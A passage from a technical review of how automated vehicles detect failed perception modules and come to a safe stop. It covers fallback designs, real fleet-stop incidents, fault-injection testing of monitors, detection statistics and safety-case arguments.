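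*Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023) describes how a vehicle in the UNICARagil research project selects its response to a failure. The vehicle constantly compares the condition of its normal driving system with that of a separate fallback called Safe Halt. If the normal system can no longer continue the trip but is still in better condition than the fallback, it brings the vehicle to a safe state itself. If the fallback is in better condition, it takes over. If neither is good enough, the vehicle brakes to a stop where it is.

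### How hard to brake

Braking as hard as possible when perception fails can cause a rear-end collision. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) gives the example of a car that can't see behind it. Such a car can continue its trip almost normally, but it should not brake harshly, because it can't tell whether someone is following closely.

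Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 100 km/h with a second car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the first car also brakes at 7 m/s², the second hits it with a speed difference of 38 km/h. If the first car brakes at 5 m/s², the second just manages to stop in time. But the gentler stop takes 77 metres instead of 55, and the first car may not be able to detect whether the extra 22 metres are clear.

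### Stopping from the last trusted scene

A car that has gone blind still remembers the last scene it perceived correctly. It can extrapolate from there by calculating every place that each road user could have reached since. A stopping path is safe if

O(t) ∩ R(t) = ∅

at every moment t until the car stands still, where O(t) is the area the car itself occupies and R(t) is the area that others could have reached. In words, the two areas must never overlap.

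R(t) grows quickly. The table assumes a pedestrian who could run in any direction at 3 metres per second and a car ahead, travelling at 50 km/h, that could brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3.

| Time since the last trusted picture | Distance the pedestrian could have covered | Length of road on which the car ahead could be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m | 1.4 m |
| 1 s | 3 m | 5.5 m |
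| 2 s | 6 m | 22 m |
| 3 s | 9 m | 43 m |

One second after perception fails, the car's last picture of the traffic is still useful, but after three seconds a pedestrian could be anywhere on an ordinary street. A car braking from 50 km/h at 4 metres per second squared needs 3.5 seconds to stop, so it has very little reliable information about its surroundings during the last part of the stop. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would halve the stopping time but increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

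The calculation also has to include road users the car has not detected. The 2026 review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes planners that place imaginary obstacles in the area a failed sensor used to cover, so that the car behaves as if the blind spot were occupied. Ackermann reviews a related method by Xue and colleagues, which turns the last detected road users into virtual ones and assumes they will behave in the worst possible way. Emzivat and colleagues also consider from how far back following drivers can see the car.

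No stopping path passes the test if planners allow for the possibility that the driver behind will accelerate into the car on purpose. They therefore have to assume that drivers behind will react and brake, and the guarantee holds only if those drivers do.

The blind car must also keep track of its own position. The same review describes a "Blind Safe Stop" that Jonasson and colleagues tested for a blackout of all external positioning. It estimates the car's position using only the wheel speeds and the angle of the steering pinion, so small errors add up. A car 1.9 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 80 centimetres to spare on each side. If its heading is wrong by one degree, it leaves the lane after 46 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 96 metres from 100 km/h, so it would stop within the lane only from the lower speed.

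*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a stop should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle does not analyse its surroundings. Such a stop may end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other manoeuvre. By that standard, simply applying the brakes does not qualify, though a stop based on careful extrapolation from a recent scene arguably does.

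### A path prepared before the failure

A car that has lost perception can't plan a good stopping path, so the planner has to prepare one while perception still works. In each planning cycle, it calculates one path for continuing the trip and another for stopping, and stores the stopping path where the fallback can read it.

The car follows its normal path only if it has found a new stopping path that passes the overlap test. Otherwise, it follows the stopping path from the previous cycle, which has already passed. The car therefore always has a safe way to stop, as long as the first path is safe and the assumptions hold. Brüdigam and colleagues use this rule in a planner that Ackermann reviews.

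The planner has to keep replacing the stored path because it goes out of date quickly. After one second at 50 km/h, the car is 14 metres further on and may have passed the lay-by where the path ended. Other road users have moved too, and the overlap test applies only if the car started braking at the planned moment. A stored path therefore needs an expiry time, and the car should start slowing down if no replacement arrives before then.

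If the supervisor takes 470 milliseconds to detect a frozen picture and the planner produces a stopping path every 100 milliseconds, the latest four or five paths may all be based on the frozen picture. The fallback should therefore keep several older paths and choose the newest one planned before the last trusted camera exposure. That path starts behind the car's current position, so the car has to join it partway along and check that it can still brake in time.

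Safe Halt stores its path as a route with a maximum speed at each point, whereas an ordinary trajectory specifies where the car should be at each moment. A car following the stored path can therefore wait ten seconds for a pedestrian and then continue from where it is. The maximum speeds make the car brake quickly to a crawl, follow the route out of the traffic at that speed, and stop gently at the end.

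Safe Halt also has sensors separate from those of the normal driving system. They monitor only the stored route, and if something is in the way, the fallback slows down or stops but never steers around it. This keeps the task simple, but the route may be wrong because the fallback does not check whether it is passable. The fallback still needs working brakes, steering and motion control, and data on the vehicle's position and speed.

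Ackermann reports that the reference version met its requirements in tests, and recommends validating it in public traffic. Safe Halt's sensors can detect a pedestrian who steps onto the route three seconds after the failure, while a blind car would have to guess whether anyone was there (see the table above).

### When all the electronics fail

*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024) covers a harder case, in which no electronic part works after the failure. The system stores hydraulic pressure, and a valve sets how hard that pressure would brake the car. While the electronics work, a computer readjusts the valve, typically every 0.25 seconds, to suit the current traffic. If a watchdog signal stops, the system releases the pressure and the car brakes at the last setting. A moderate force holds the steering wheel at its current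 angle, so the car follows a curve of known radius. Researchers in Karlsruhe built a hydraulic prototype into a Volkswagen Golf.

The computer doesn't know when in the next 0.25 seconds the failure will come, if it comes at all. At the system's top speed of 160 km/h, the car travels 11 metres in that time, so the stopping point can vary by as much. The computer therefore chooses the deceleration a with the lowest average risk over all possible failure times t_f:

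average risk = (1/Δt) ∫ P(t_f, a) dt_f

The integral runs over the 0.25-second interval Δt, and P adds up the risk along the whole stop. P is high if the car would cross another vehicle's path or come to rest on railway tracks. In the paper's example, the car has to brake gently enough for the driver behind and firmly enough not to roll into the road ahead.

The valve also takes up to 0.08 seconds to move through its full range, from 1 to 9 metres per second squared. The failure can therefore happen while the valve is between two settings. The calculation includes the probability of this, which is up to 32%.

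If only the perception module hangs, the computer may keep adjusting the valve based on an old scene, unless the watchdog signal depends on fresh perception output.

### From warning to standstill

The supervisor needs fixed rules for moving between reactions. Engineers usually write them as a state machine, a list of states with the conditions for entering and leaving each. A plausible version for perception failures has four:

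| State | Reason for entering | What the car does | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A late list or a brief disagreement between sensors | Stops accelerating and increases its distance from others | Back to normal after several seconds of good output |
| Degraded driving | Confirmed loss of part of perception | Drives more slowly and avoids manoeuvres towards the blind side | Back to normal after a successful restart and tests |
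| Manoeuvre | The remaining view is too small to continue | Follows the stopping path | Normally only to standstill |
| Stopped | The manoeuvre is complete | Holds the brakes, switches on the hazard lights and calls an operator | Only after the cause is gone and someone confirms it |

A severe failure can take the car straight from normal driving to the manoeuvre.

Degraded driving needs a time limit, because a second failure could leave the car without any perception. If the remaining channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of losing it is one in 60,000 during ten minutes of degraded driving and one in 1,250 during an eight-hour shift.

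The supervisor also can't tell from speed alone when the manoeuvre is finished, because a car that has stopped for a pedestrian halfway to the hard shoulder has the same zero speed as one that has arrived. Ackermann therefore requires Safe Halt to report when the manoeuvre is finished, since an operator might otherwise open the doors in the middle of a lane.

### Restarting a module on the move

A crashed detector may work again after a restart, which could spare the car a stop. The restart has to run in the background while something else drives:

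1. The supervisor blocks the module's output, so that the planner can't receive half-finished lists.
2. It restarts the process, which reloads the network's weights.
3. The module processes a stored picture with a known answer.
4. It processes live pictures for several seconds, and the supervisor compares its lists with those of the fallback.
5. The planner starts using the module again.

With the figures from the standby computer example, loading the weights takes one second and confirming the first objects takes another half second, so the car travels at least 21 metres at 50 km/h before step 4 can properly begin. Restarting the whole computer takes 6.5 seconds. By then, a car braking gently from 50 km/h has been stationary for three seconds, so a full restart can prevent a stop only if the car has a fallback that can keep driving.

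The fault may also return after the restart. If a particular image crashed the module, a similar one may crash it again, and if the weights in storage are corrupted, reloading them won't fix them. A limit of one restart attempt per trip, or two at most, seems sensible.

A module that keeps failing and recovering is worse than one that stops working permanently. Suppose a detector repeatedly works for four seconds and then hangs for one. If the supervisor returns control to the normal planner whenever a new object list arrives, control switches between the planner and the fallback 24 times a minute. Each new plan starts from slightly different estimates, so the steering may jerk.

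The usual remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. The supervisor could raise the alarm when the latest list is more than 500 milliseconds old, but return control only after the age has stayed below 400 milliseconds for ten seconds. The detector in the example never stays below that limit for ten seconds, so it never gets control back. A counter should cover slower cycles. After a second alarm within, say, half an hour, the car completes its manoeuvre even if the module recovers.

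It makes sense to let the car switch back to a recovered module only before it starts to leave its lane. A car halfway onto the hard shoulder has already slowed down and signalled, and drivers behind have begun to pass it, so turning back would surprise them.

Kröger and Brettin point out that ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a stopped vehicle resumes its trip, but that neither regulations nor standards specify in detail how the vehicle should leave its position. An operator could let it limp to a safer place, but the connection might fail on the way, or the faulty car might swerve into a faster lane. Other road users who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move. In some cases, both staying and moving may be unacceptable.

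### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The largest known example of self-driving cars stopping together involved Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. One evening, police in Wuhan received reports that its cars were blocking roads (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with their hazard lights on (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026).

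Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. According to Financial News (2026), the emergency button unlocked the doors, but many people thought it too dangerous to step out among moving cars. Police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) notes that videos showed some of the cars being hit from behind.

The police gave a suspected system failure as the cause. A hundred days later, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reported more specifically that the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. The article names no source for this, but two earlier accounts are consistent with it. The officer whom Financial News quotes said that signals to around 100 cars were cut simultaneously,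 and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that a customer service agent told one passenger there was a network fault. In early September, when the service had returned to some outlying districts, FintecDaily wrote that the company had still not published the cause.

None of these reports describes a failed perception module. If the cloud explanation is right, the cars' perception was probably still working and provided enough information to pull over, but the cars reacted as if it had failed. A draft Chinese standard would require vehicles to handle such a loss of connection using their onboard systems.

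The case also shows a problem that wouldn't appear in a test with one car. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, reports the view of Chinese media that a safe stop may be right for a single car but becomes a new hazard when dozens stop at once. This is because recovery takes longer when many cars stop. If ten crews each need 20 minutes to clear a car, a single stopped car is cleared in 20 minutes, but the last of 100 waits more than three hours.

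### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis stood still at junctions. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that human drivers had to swerve around the taxis.

Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the power cut caused so many requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo announced an update that would let the cars take a regional power cut into account and make more decisions without remote help.

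An industry insider cited by FintecDaily blames the minimal-risk strategy here too, but Waymo's account suggests that the cars were delayed by a queue for permission to proceed. By that account, their perception was working and they had recognised that the traffic lights were out, but there were too few people to give permission to the whole fleet promptly.

### Cruise's pull-over, October 2023

The third case shows the opposite danger, that a car moves when it should stay where it is. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

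In its November 2023 report to the US regulator on a recall of 950 vehicles, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, a type for which it was programmed to leave the traffic lane. Cruise also commissioned an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the pedestrian's legs were visible to one of the side cameras. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

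The perception module was still running, but it failed to keep track of a person under the car and reported no fault. The state machine should therefore not assume that pulling over is always safer than standing still. After any collision, a car needs evidence that the space under and around it is clear before it moves again, and the absence of detected objects is not enough.

Tandon and colleagues appear to describe the same case as one where a sudden stop caused more harm, but according to Cruise's report, the additional harm came when the car moved off after stopping.

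### Is a halt safe by default?

The idea of a minimal risk condition rests on the assumptions that less motion means less risk and that traffic can adapt to a stationary car. Tandon and colleagues argue that these assumptions may be false in a city. They cite a driverless taxi that blocked an ambulance after a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026, and about ten that stopped together in San Francisco's narrow North Beach streets in 2023. During severe weather in Austin, several driverless taxis pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Each time, stopping reduced the car's own risk but caused problems for other people.

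Tandon and colleagues' list of 11 entries, drawn from news reports, hearings and official documents, supports the claim that stops can do harm, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. They state that the list is not comprehensive, and nobody counted the stops that prevented a crash. Only seven of the entries are mainly about stopping, and one of those concerns a delivery robot. The other four include a car that drove away from police.

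Their remedy is also meant for cars with working perception. They want vehicles to understand gestures and spoken instructions, recognise the authority of police officers, and accept help from remote staff. One system they cite recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time under controlled conditions. A car whose perception module has failed can't detect those gestures, and the failure in Wuhan may have been in the connection to remote staff.

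*Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and proposes that a car with gaps in its perception should drive on cautiously, guided by a large language model's general knowledge of traffic, partly because emergency stops disrupt the flow. This may work for a gap, but it does not restore the missing view. A language model can infer that a pedestrian might be behind a van, but not whether one is there.

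Despite the risks of stopping, a car whose perception has failed is usually more dangerous moving than stopped. While it is moving, nobody on board can react to what lies ahead. Once it has stopped, other road users can still see it and go around it. The case for stopping is strongest in towns, where a driver at 50 km/h needs about 37 metres to react and stop. At 130 km/h, a driver needs about 160 metres, so a car that stops just past a bend on a motorway may be hit before anyone can avoid it. Even there, driving on without perception can help only if the car knows where the road goes and that it is clear.

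The two positions mostly apply to different situations. Stopping at once is justified when a car has lost all perception, but a car with a lost connection, a confusing junction ahead or one dead camera usually has enough information to do something better than stop immediately. Stopping at once for every alarm leads to scenes like those in Wuhan.

Fail-operational designs try to avoid the choice by keeping enough perception to reach a good stopping place. They cost more, and a fault that affects both channels defeats them. Whether they are worth it depends on three quantities that Gyllenhammar and colleagues identify, in work that Kröger and Brettin discuss: how often cars perform the manoeuvre, how risky the final position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. Adding the risk of the manoeuvre itself gives a rough formula for the expected harm per kilometre:

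f × (m + r × T)

Here f is the number of manoeuvres per kilometre, m is the risk of each manoeuvre, r is the risk per minute where the car stops, and T is the number of minutes it stays there. Fewer false alarms reduce f. A second perception channel can reduce m and r by letting the car reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in its lane. More recovery crews reduce T, unless the whole fleet stops at the same time.

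A fallback like Safe Halt is a compromise that keeps just enough perception for the car to move slowly out of traffic along a prepared route. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* still calls fail-safe supervision an open research problem, and notes that few designs include an analysis of how the emergency manoeuvre depends on the upstream perception modules.

Kröger and Brettin suggest ruling out, before the trip begins, any stretch of road where the car could not stop with acceptable risk, even if it can handle the stretch when everything works. A car whose fallback can only stop in lane would then have to avoid a long motorway tunnel without a hard shoulder, and a car that loses its second channel on the way would have to leave at the last exit before the tunnel.

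## Testing whether the monitors work

Perception modules fail too rarely for engineers to test the supervisor by waiting for real failures. Instead, they use fault injection, causing faults on purpose and recording what happens. They can use the tool described in Tecnalia's *Sabotage* to compare a fault-free simulation with a faulty one. If the two runs are identical up to the moment of the fault, any later difference comes from the fault or from the car's reaction to it.

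### Five ways to break a perception module

| Fault | How to cause it | What should raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A script kills the process | A timeout, or the operating system's report that the process has ended |
| Hang | A stop signal suspends the process, which stays in the process list | A timeout on the output or the heartbeat |
| Late output | A program between the detector and the planner holds back each object list | A check of the picture's age |
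| Frozen input | A program between the camera and the detector keeps resending the last picture | The picture counter, or a comparison of raw pictures |
| Corrupted weights | A tool flips bits in the weights in memory | A checksum over the weights, or a known-answer test |

Suspending the process can give a misleadingly good result. On Linux, a stop signal pauses every thread, including a side thread that sends heartbeats. A supervisor that relies on those heartbeats would pass the test but miss a real hang in which only the network's thread is stuck and the heartbeats continue. Engineers should therefore also test with only the network's thread blocked.

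The frozen picture also needs two tests. In one, the resent picture keeps its original exposure time and counter value, and in the other, each copy gets new ones. Both tests are needed because different checks detect the two cases.

*Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a program that delays or alters messages in a driverless racing car. The program receives every message on the selected channels and forwards it unchanged until someone sets a fault, so the car's other programs need no changes. A similar program in *ROS Help Desk* (2025) drops, delays or corrupts camera and lidar messages with a chosen probability. Either program may add a small delay even when no fault is set, so the fault-free run should include it too.

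Silent failures are harder to produce on demand, because engineers would have to find a scene that the network gets wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* avoids this by recording the car's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle in the way. The car then behaves as if the network had missed the obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues add that the tests must cover every threat the safety analysis has identified, since a monitor may detect some much better than others.

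### Simulation, the real computer and the test track

Testing can start with simulation, which is the fastest method. According to ASAM's *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, engineers can test a software model against hundreds of faults per minute, with perfectly reproducible results.

The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the driving software runs on the kind of computer a car would use while a simulator supplies the sensor data and carries out the driving commands. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) use an NVIDIA Jetson that processes camera images ten times a second. They point out that simulation alone can't fully capture varying running times, irregular scheduling and faults in the embedded computer.

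Some faults need to be tested on the car's real computer, such as a hot processor that lowers its clock speed, programs that compete for memory, a graphics processor that stops responding, or a watchdog that restarts the machine. A simulation can imitate the effects, for example by delaying every object list by 50 milliseconds, but the tester has to choose the length of the delay. Tests on the real computer show how long the delay is and what else slows down with it.

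These tests run in real time. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that each run takes two minutes to prepare and ten minutes to drive, so 1,000 runs take 200 hours. They also trained a language model to write the test scenarios, which they estimate cuts the preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to ten minutes. For 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, the total falls only from 440 to 203 hours, because the runs still take 200 hours.

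Test results also depend on the manoeuvre. When the test computer lost 1% of its camera pictures, the car completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres, but at 10% it completed only 55%. When the car followed another vehicle instead, its success rate fell only from 99.6% to 94%. Tests that only involve following would therefore understate the effect of lost pictures.

A test track adds real brakes, tyres and sensors. It can show whether brake pressure builds up as quickly as assumed in the time budget and whether the car stays in its lane. The timing of the fault has to be repeatable, and the patent *Systems and methods for injecting faults into an autonomy system* (2023) describes rules that trigger a fault when the driving data meet set conditions. An engineer could specify, for example, that the camera freezes at 50 km/h, 40 metres before a foam obstacle. Track testing is slow and expensive,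 so it makes sense to check only a small selection of the results from the other two stages this way.

### Four measures, and alarms that come too late

A test campaign should report at least four results:

- the share of injected faults that the supervisor detects
- the time from the fault to the alarm, including the slowest cases
- the number of false alarms per hour of fault-free driving
- the share of runs in which the car reaches a safe state

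The share of detected faults is the figure most often quoted, but it can make a useless monitor look excellent. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h with an obstacle 40 metres ahead, the car has to start braking within about 1.5 seconds. The steps after the alarm take 0.6 seconds, so the alarm must come within 0.9 seconds. Suppose engineers inject 1,000 faults into this scene and compare two monitors:

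| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 990 (99%) | 900 (90%) |
| Faults detected within 0.9 seconds | 50 (5%) | 900 (90%) |

Monitor A detects more faults, but in 95% of cases the car still hits the obstacle. An average detection time can also hide alarms that come too late to prevent a collision. If 95 alarms take 0.2 seconds and five take three seconds, the average is only 0.34 seconds.

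The mathematical model of accident risk in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) has separate states for late recognition and false alarms. Late recognition has its own state because a car that recognises a hazard late may crash even if it brakes, and false alarms have one because sudden braking can surprise the drivers behind.

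False alarms per hour are more informative than a percentage. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, report false alarm rates between 0.4% and 1% for a simulated braking monitor. The simulation ran at ten steps per second, so if each step counts separately, the monitor raised between 144 and 360 false alarms per hour.

A test program can record whether the car reached a safe state by reading the minimal risk manoeuvre status that Autoware provides. It should also check the car's position and speed in the simulator, because Autoware is the software under test and its status could be wrong.

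### What a clean record proves

Suppose a supervisor detects every fault in n independent trials. Its true miss rate p may still be above zero, because even a flawed supervisor can have a lucky run. The chance of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If the supervisor misses no faults in 3,000 trials, its miss rate for such faults is below about 0.1%. One miss in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so engineers would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. At 12 minutes per run, 3,000 trials on one test computer take 25 days without a break.

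The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If the supervisor raises none in T hours of fault-free driving, the rate is below about 3/T per hour. Showing that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours therefore takes 3,000 hours without one.

Repeating the same fault in the same scene 3,000 times doesn't provide 3,000 independent trials. The bound also covers only the kinds of fault that engineers injected, in the proportions they chose. If the 3,000 trials consist of 300 for each of ten kinds of fault, the bound for any one kind is 1%, and that is the relevant bound if most faults on the road are of that kind.

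Trials in which the fault has no effect don't count either. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, flipped bits in a graphics processor running NVIDIA's driving software. Of 2,400 injections, 7.35% made the software crash or hang, and another 1.9% changed the driving commands without an error message. A supervisor that detects crashes and hangs would therefore have been tested in only about 176 runs. Even if it had caught every one, its miss rate could be as high as 1.7%, not the 0.1% calculated from all 2,400 runs. Jha and colleagues did not test such a supervisor, but they expected backup systems to handle the crashes and hangs.

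### Random faults and targeted ones

The same study shows how little a clean record can say about other faults. In several weeks of testing, 5,000 random injections did not cause a single dangerous situation. By the 3/n rule, fewer than 0.06% of such random faults are dangerous. Jha and colleagues then used a tool called DriveFI to search for faults that would be. DriveFI calculates a safety margin

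δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A statistical model of the driving software predicts how a wrong value, such as a deleted obstacle or too much throttle, would change the car's motion. The tool selects the faults that would turn a positive margin into zero or less.

In less than four hours, DriveFI found 561 such faults in simulated drives with Apollo. When the researchers injected them, 460 led to dangerous situations, mostly accidents involving pedestrians. Trying every fault at every moment of one drive would have taken 615 days. The 460 faults were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 camera frames, such as those in which the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. These are good moments to test a supervisor because a late alarm then has consequences.

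Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found a similar contrast with corrupted weights. They flipped two bits in the network of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. When they picked the bits at random, the simulated car left its lane in 1% of runs, no more often than without a fault. When they searched for the most damaging bits and flipped them at the most dangerous moments, the car left its lane in 76% of runs and came too close to the vehicle ahead in 42%.

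The search looks for the worst cases, so these percentages don't measure how often a random memory error would be dangerous. But those cases are a demanding test of how quickly a monitor detects a fault. The most damaging flips for steering to the right led to a dangerous situation after 1.3 seconds on average. A known-answer test that runs once a second and takes 20 milliseconds might reveal the fault only 0.3 seconds before the situation becomes dangerous.

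### HALO, a supervisor for a racing car

Aron Harder, Amar Kulkarni and Madhur Behl of the University of Virginia describe in *HALO* how they derived a set of monitors from a failure analysis and used them on a full-size driverless racing car. The car competed in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, where speeds can reach 280 km/h. The team rated three types of fault by frequency and severity:

| Fault type | Example | Frequency | Severity | Overall rating |
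|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node health | A program crashes or stalls | At most about once a season | Critical | Major |
| Data health | The position is late or inaccurate | At least once a week | Marginal | Major |
| Behavioural safety | The car moves back in front of an opponent too early | Every time on the track | Critical | High |

"Critical" means a crash is likely unless something intervenes. The most common and dangerous faults were therefore wrong decisions by programs that were running normally.

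Four monitors cover these faults. Graceful Stop slows the car to a standstill if it receives no satellite position for 500 milliseconds, nothing over the team's radio link for ten seconds, or no signal from the race officials for 25 seconds. The two radio limits are long because parts of the track have poor reception. The team chose 500 milliseconds because they considered 20 metres the farthest the car could safely travel without a new satellite position, and it covers that distance in 500 milliseconds at 40 metres per second (144 km/h). At 280 km/h it would travel 39 metres in the same time.

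The Node Health Monitor checks the heartbeats of six components. If one stops, the monitor normally asks Graceful Stop to halt the car. If Graceful Stop has crashed, the monitor sets the target speed to zero itself, and if the speed controller has crashed too, it sends a moderate brake command directly. If the program that passes commands to the vehicle has failed, the monitor can only shut off the engine. Graceful Stop also checks the Node Health Monitor's heartbeat.

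The Topic Multiplexer chooses the best source for the car's position. The fourth monitor enforces the race officials' signals and lets the car move back in front of an opponent only after several recent distance readings show a gap of at least 30 metres.

The neural network that detects other cars is not among the six components with a heartbeat, and no monitor checks its output directly. If it hangs, a simpler lidar method and the radar can still detect other cars, but HALO has no alarm specific to that failure. If the lidar data stop, the monitor alerts the team in the pits, who decide whether the car may continue.

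The results consist of three examples recorded on the track:

1. The combined position estimate became inaccurate while satellite positioning remained good. The Topic Multiplexer switched to the satellite data, which arrived 20 times a second instead of 100.
2. The Topic Multiplexer crashed. After 500 milliseconds without a heartbeat, the Node Health Monitor began supplying the position itself. When the positioning software crashed as well, it ordered a stop.
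3. During an overtaking manoeuvre, perception repeatedly lost the other car and sometimes wrongly placed it safely behind. The monitor delayed the move back until the readings consistently showed a gap of about 53 metres.

The monitors worked as intended each time, but three hand-picked examples can't provide a detection rate. Even three successes in independent random trials would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. The paper reports neither a false alarm rate nor a range of detection times. The team explains that limited track time prevented rigorous testing of each module.

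### When a better network makes the monitor worse

Test results can also go out of date when engineers improve the network and leave the monitor unchanged. Terrosi and colleagues tested this in simulation with five successive versions of a neural network that drove a car. A separate monitor used lidar and conventional software to trigger emergency braking. Each version first drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, and each drive ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the drives with the monitor and let it brake during the last two seconds before each crash. They counted the monitor as successful only if it prevented the crash, so an alarm that came too late was a failure.

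| Traffic | Network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more often when both ran with it. The monitor still made every version safer.

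To see how this can happen, suppose that some dangerous situations are easy for the monitor, which prevents 95% of the resulting crashes, and others are hard, so it prevents only 10%. An update can then have very different effects:

| Network | Easy situations | Hard situations | Crashes prevented | Remaining crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90 | 10 | 87% | 13.5 |
| Update removes easy situations | 10 | 10 | 53% | 9.5 |
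| Update also adds hard ones | 10 | 15 | 44% | 14 |

Both updates make the network much safer on its own and the monitor less effective. The car as a whole becomes less safe only if the hard situations become more frequent. A perception monitor could also become less effective if extra training removes the errors it detects well and leaves the ones it misses.

It is therefore wrong to estimate the new network's crash rate with the monitor by multiplying its crash rate without the monitor by the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent with the old network. For version 5, this calculation predicts an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all traffic levels, but the simulation produced 0.174.

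The cars in this experiment were far worse than any real product, the five versions came from a single training process, and the experiment did not allow unnecessary braking by the monitor to cause accidents. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. They conclude that engineers need to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

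An updated network may fail in different situations from the old one, so replaying the old failures isn't enough to test the monitors. Tests that kill or suspend the process depend less on what the network has learned, so fewer of them may be needed. But if the new network runs more slowly, engineers have to measure its running times again and check the timeouts for false alarms. A company that updates its network every month and repeats all 3,000 trials each time will keep one test computer busy for 25 days a month.

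## Justifying the design in a safety case

An assessor needs more than test results to decide whether a car may drive without a human. A safety case connects the results in an argument that breaks one claim about the whole car into smaller claims, until evidence can directly support or refute each one. For perception failures, a suitable top claim is "loss of perception does not cause unreasonable risk".

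### From the top claim to the evidence

This claim is too vague to test, so engineers first have to define its terms. "Loss" should include late, frozen and silently wrong output as well as software crashes. "Unreasonable" needs a limit, such as a maximum number of collisions per hour of driving. The claim also needs to state where the car will drive and its top speed, because a car that can stop safely in a town may not be able to on a motorway.

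The claim then splits into five parts. The table uses the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h with an obstacle 40 metres ahead. The detection share and the limit on false stops are invented.

| Sub-claim | Meaning in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The supervisor detects at least 99% of each type of failure | Fault injection for each type, and an analysis of which types can occur |
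| Timeliness | The alarm comes within 0.9 seconds | The slowest detection times on the car's real computer, and brake tests |
| Safe reaction | The car stops without leaving its lane or causing a rear-end collision | Track tests, simulated stops in traffic, and a survey of stopping places on the route |
| Independence | No single event disables both the module and its supervisor | An analysis of shared power, clocks, cooling, software, sensors and training data, and tests that cut each shared supply |
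| Acceptable false stops | The car stops without need less than once in 1,000 hours | Fault-free driving hours, and an estimate of the risk of each stop |

All five claims have to be true of the same car. If a company tests whether alarms come in time with a 150-millisecond timeout, and whether false stops are rare with a 340-millisecond timeout, it makes each claim easier to support but doesn't show that any car satisfies both.

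Detection is the hardest of the five to complete, because engineers can only inject failures that somebody has thought of.

### The Adelard templates

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote reusable safety arguments for autonomous systems with machine learning. The UK's defence research laboratory paid for the work. Each argument consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that links the two. A side claim justifies each step, for example by explaining why the sub-claims together establish the claim above them.

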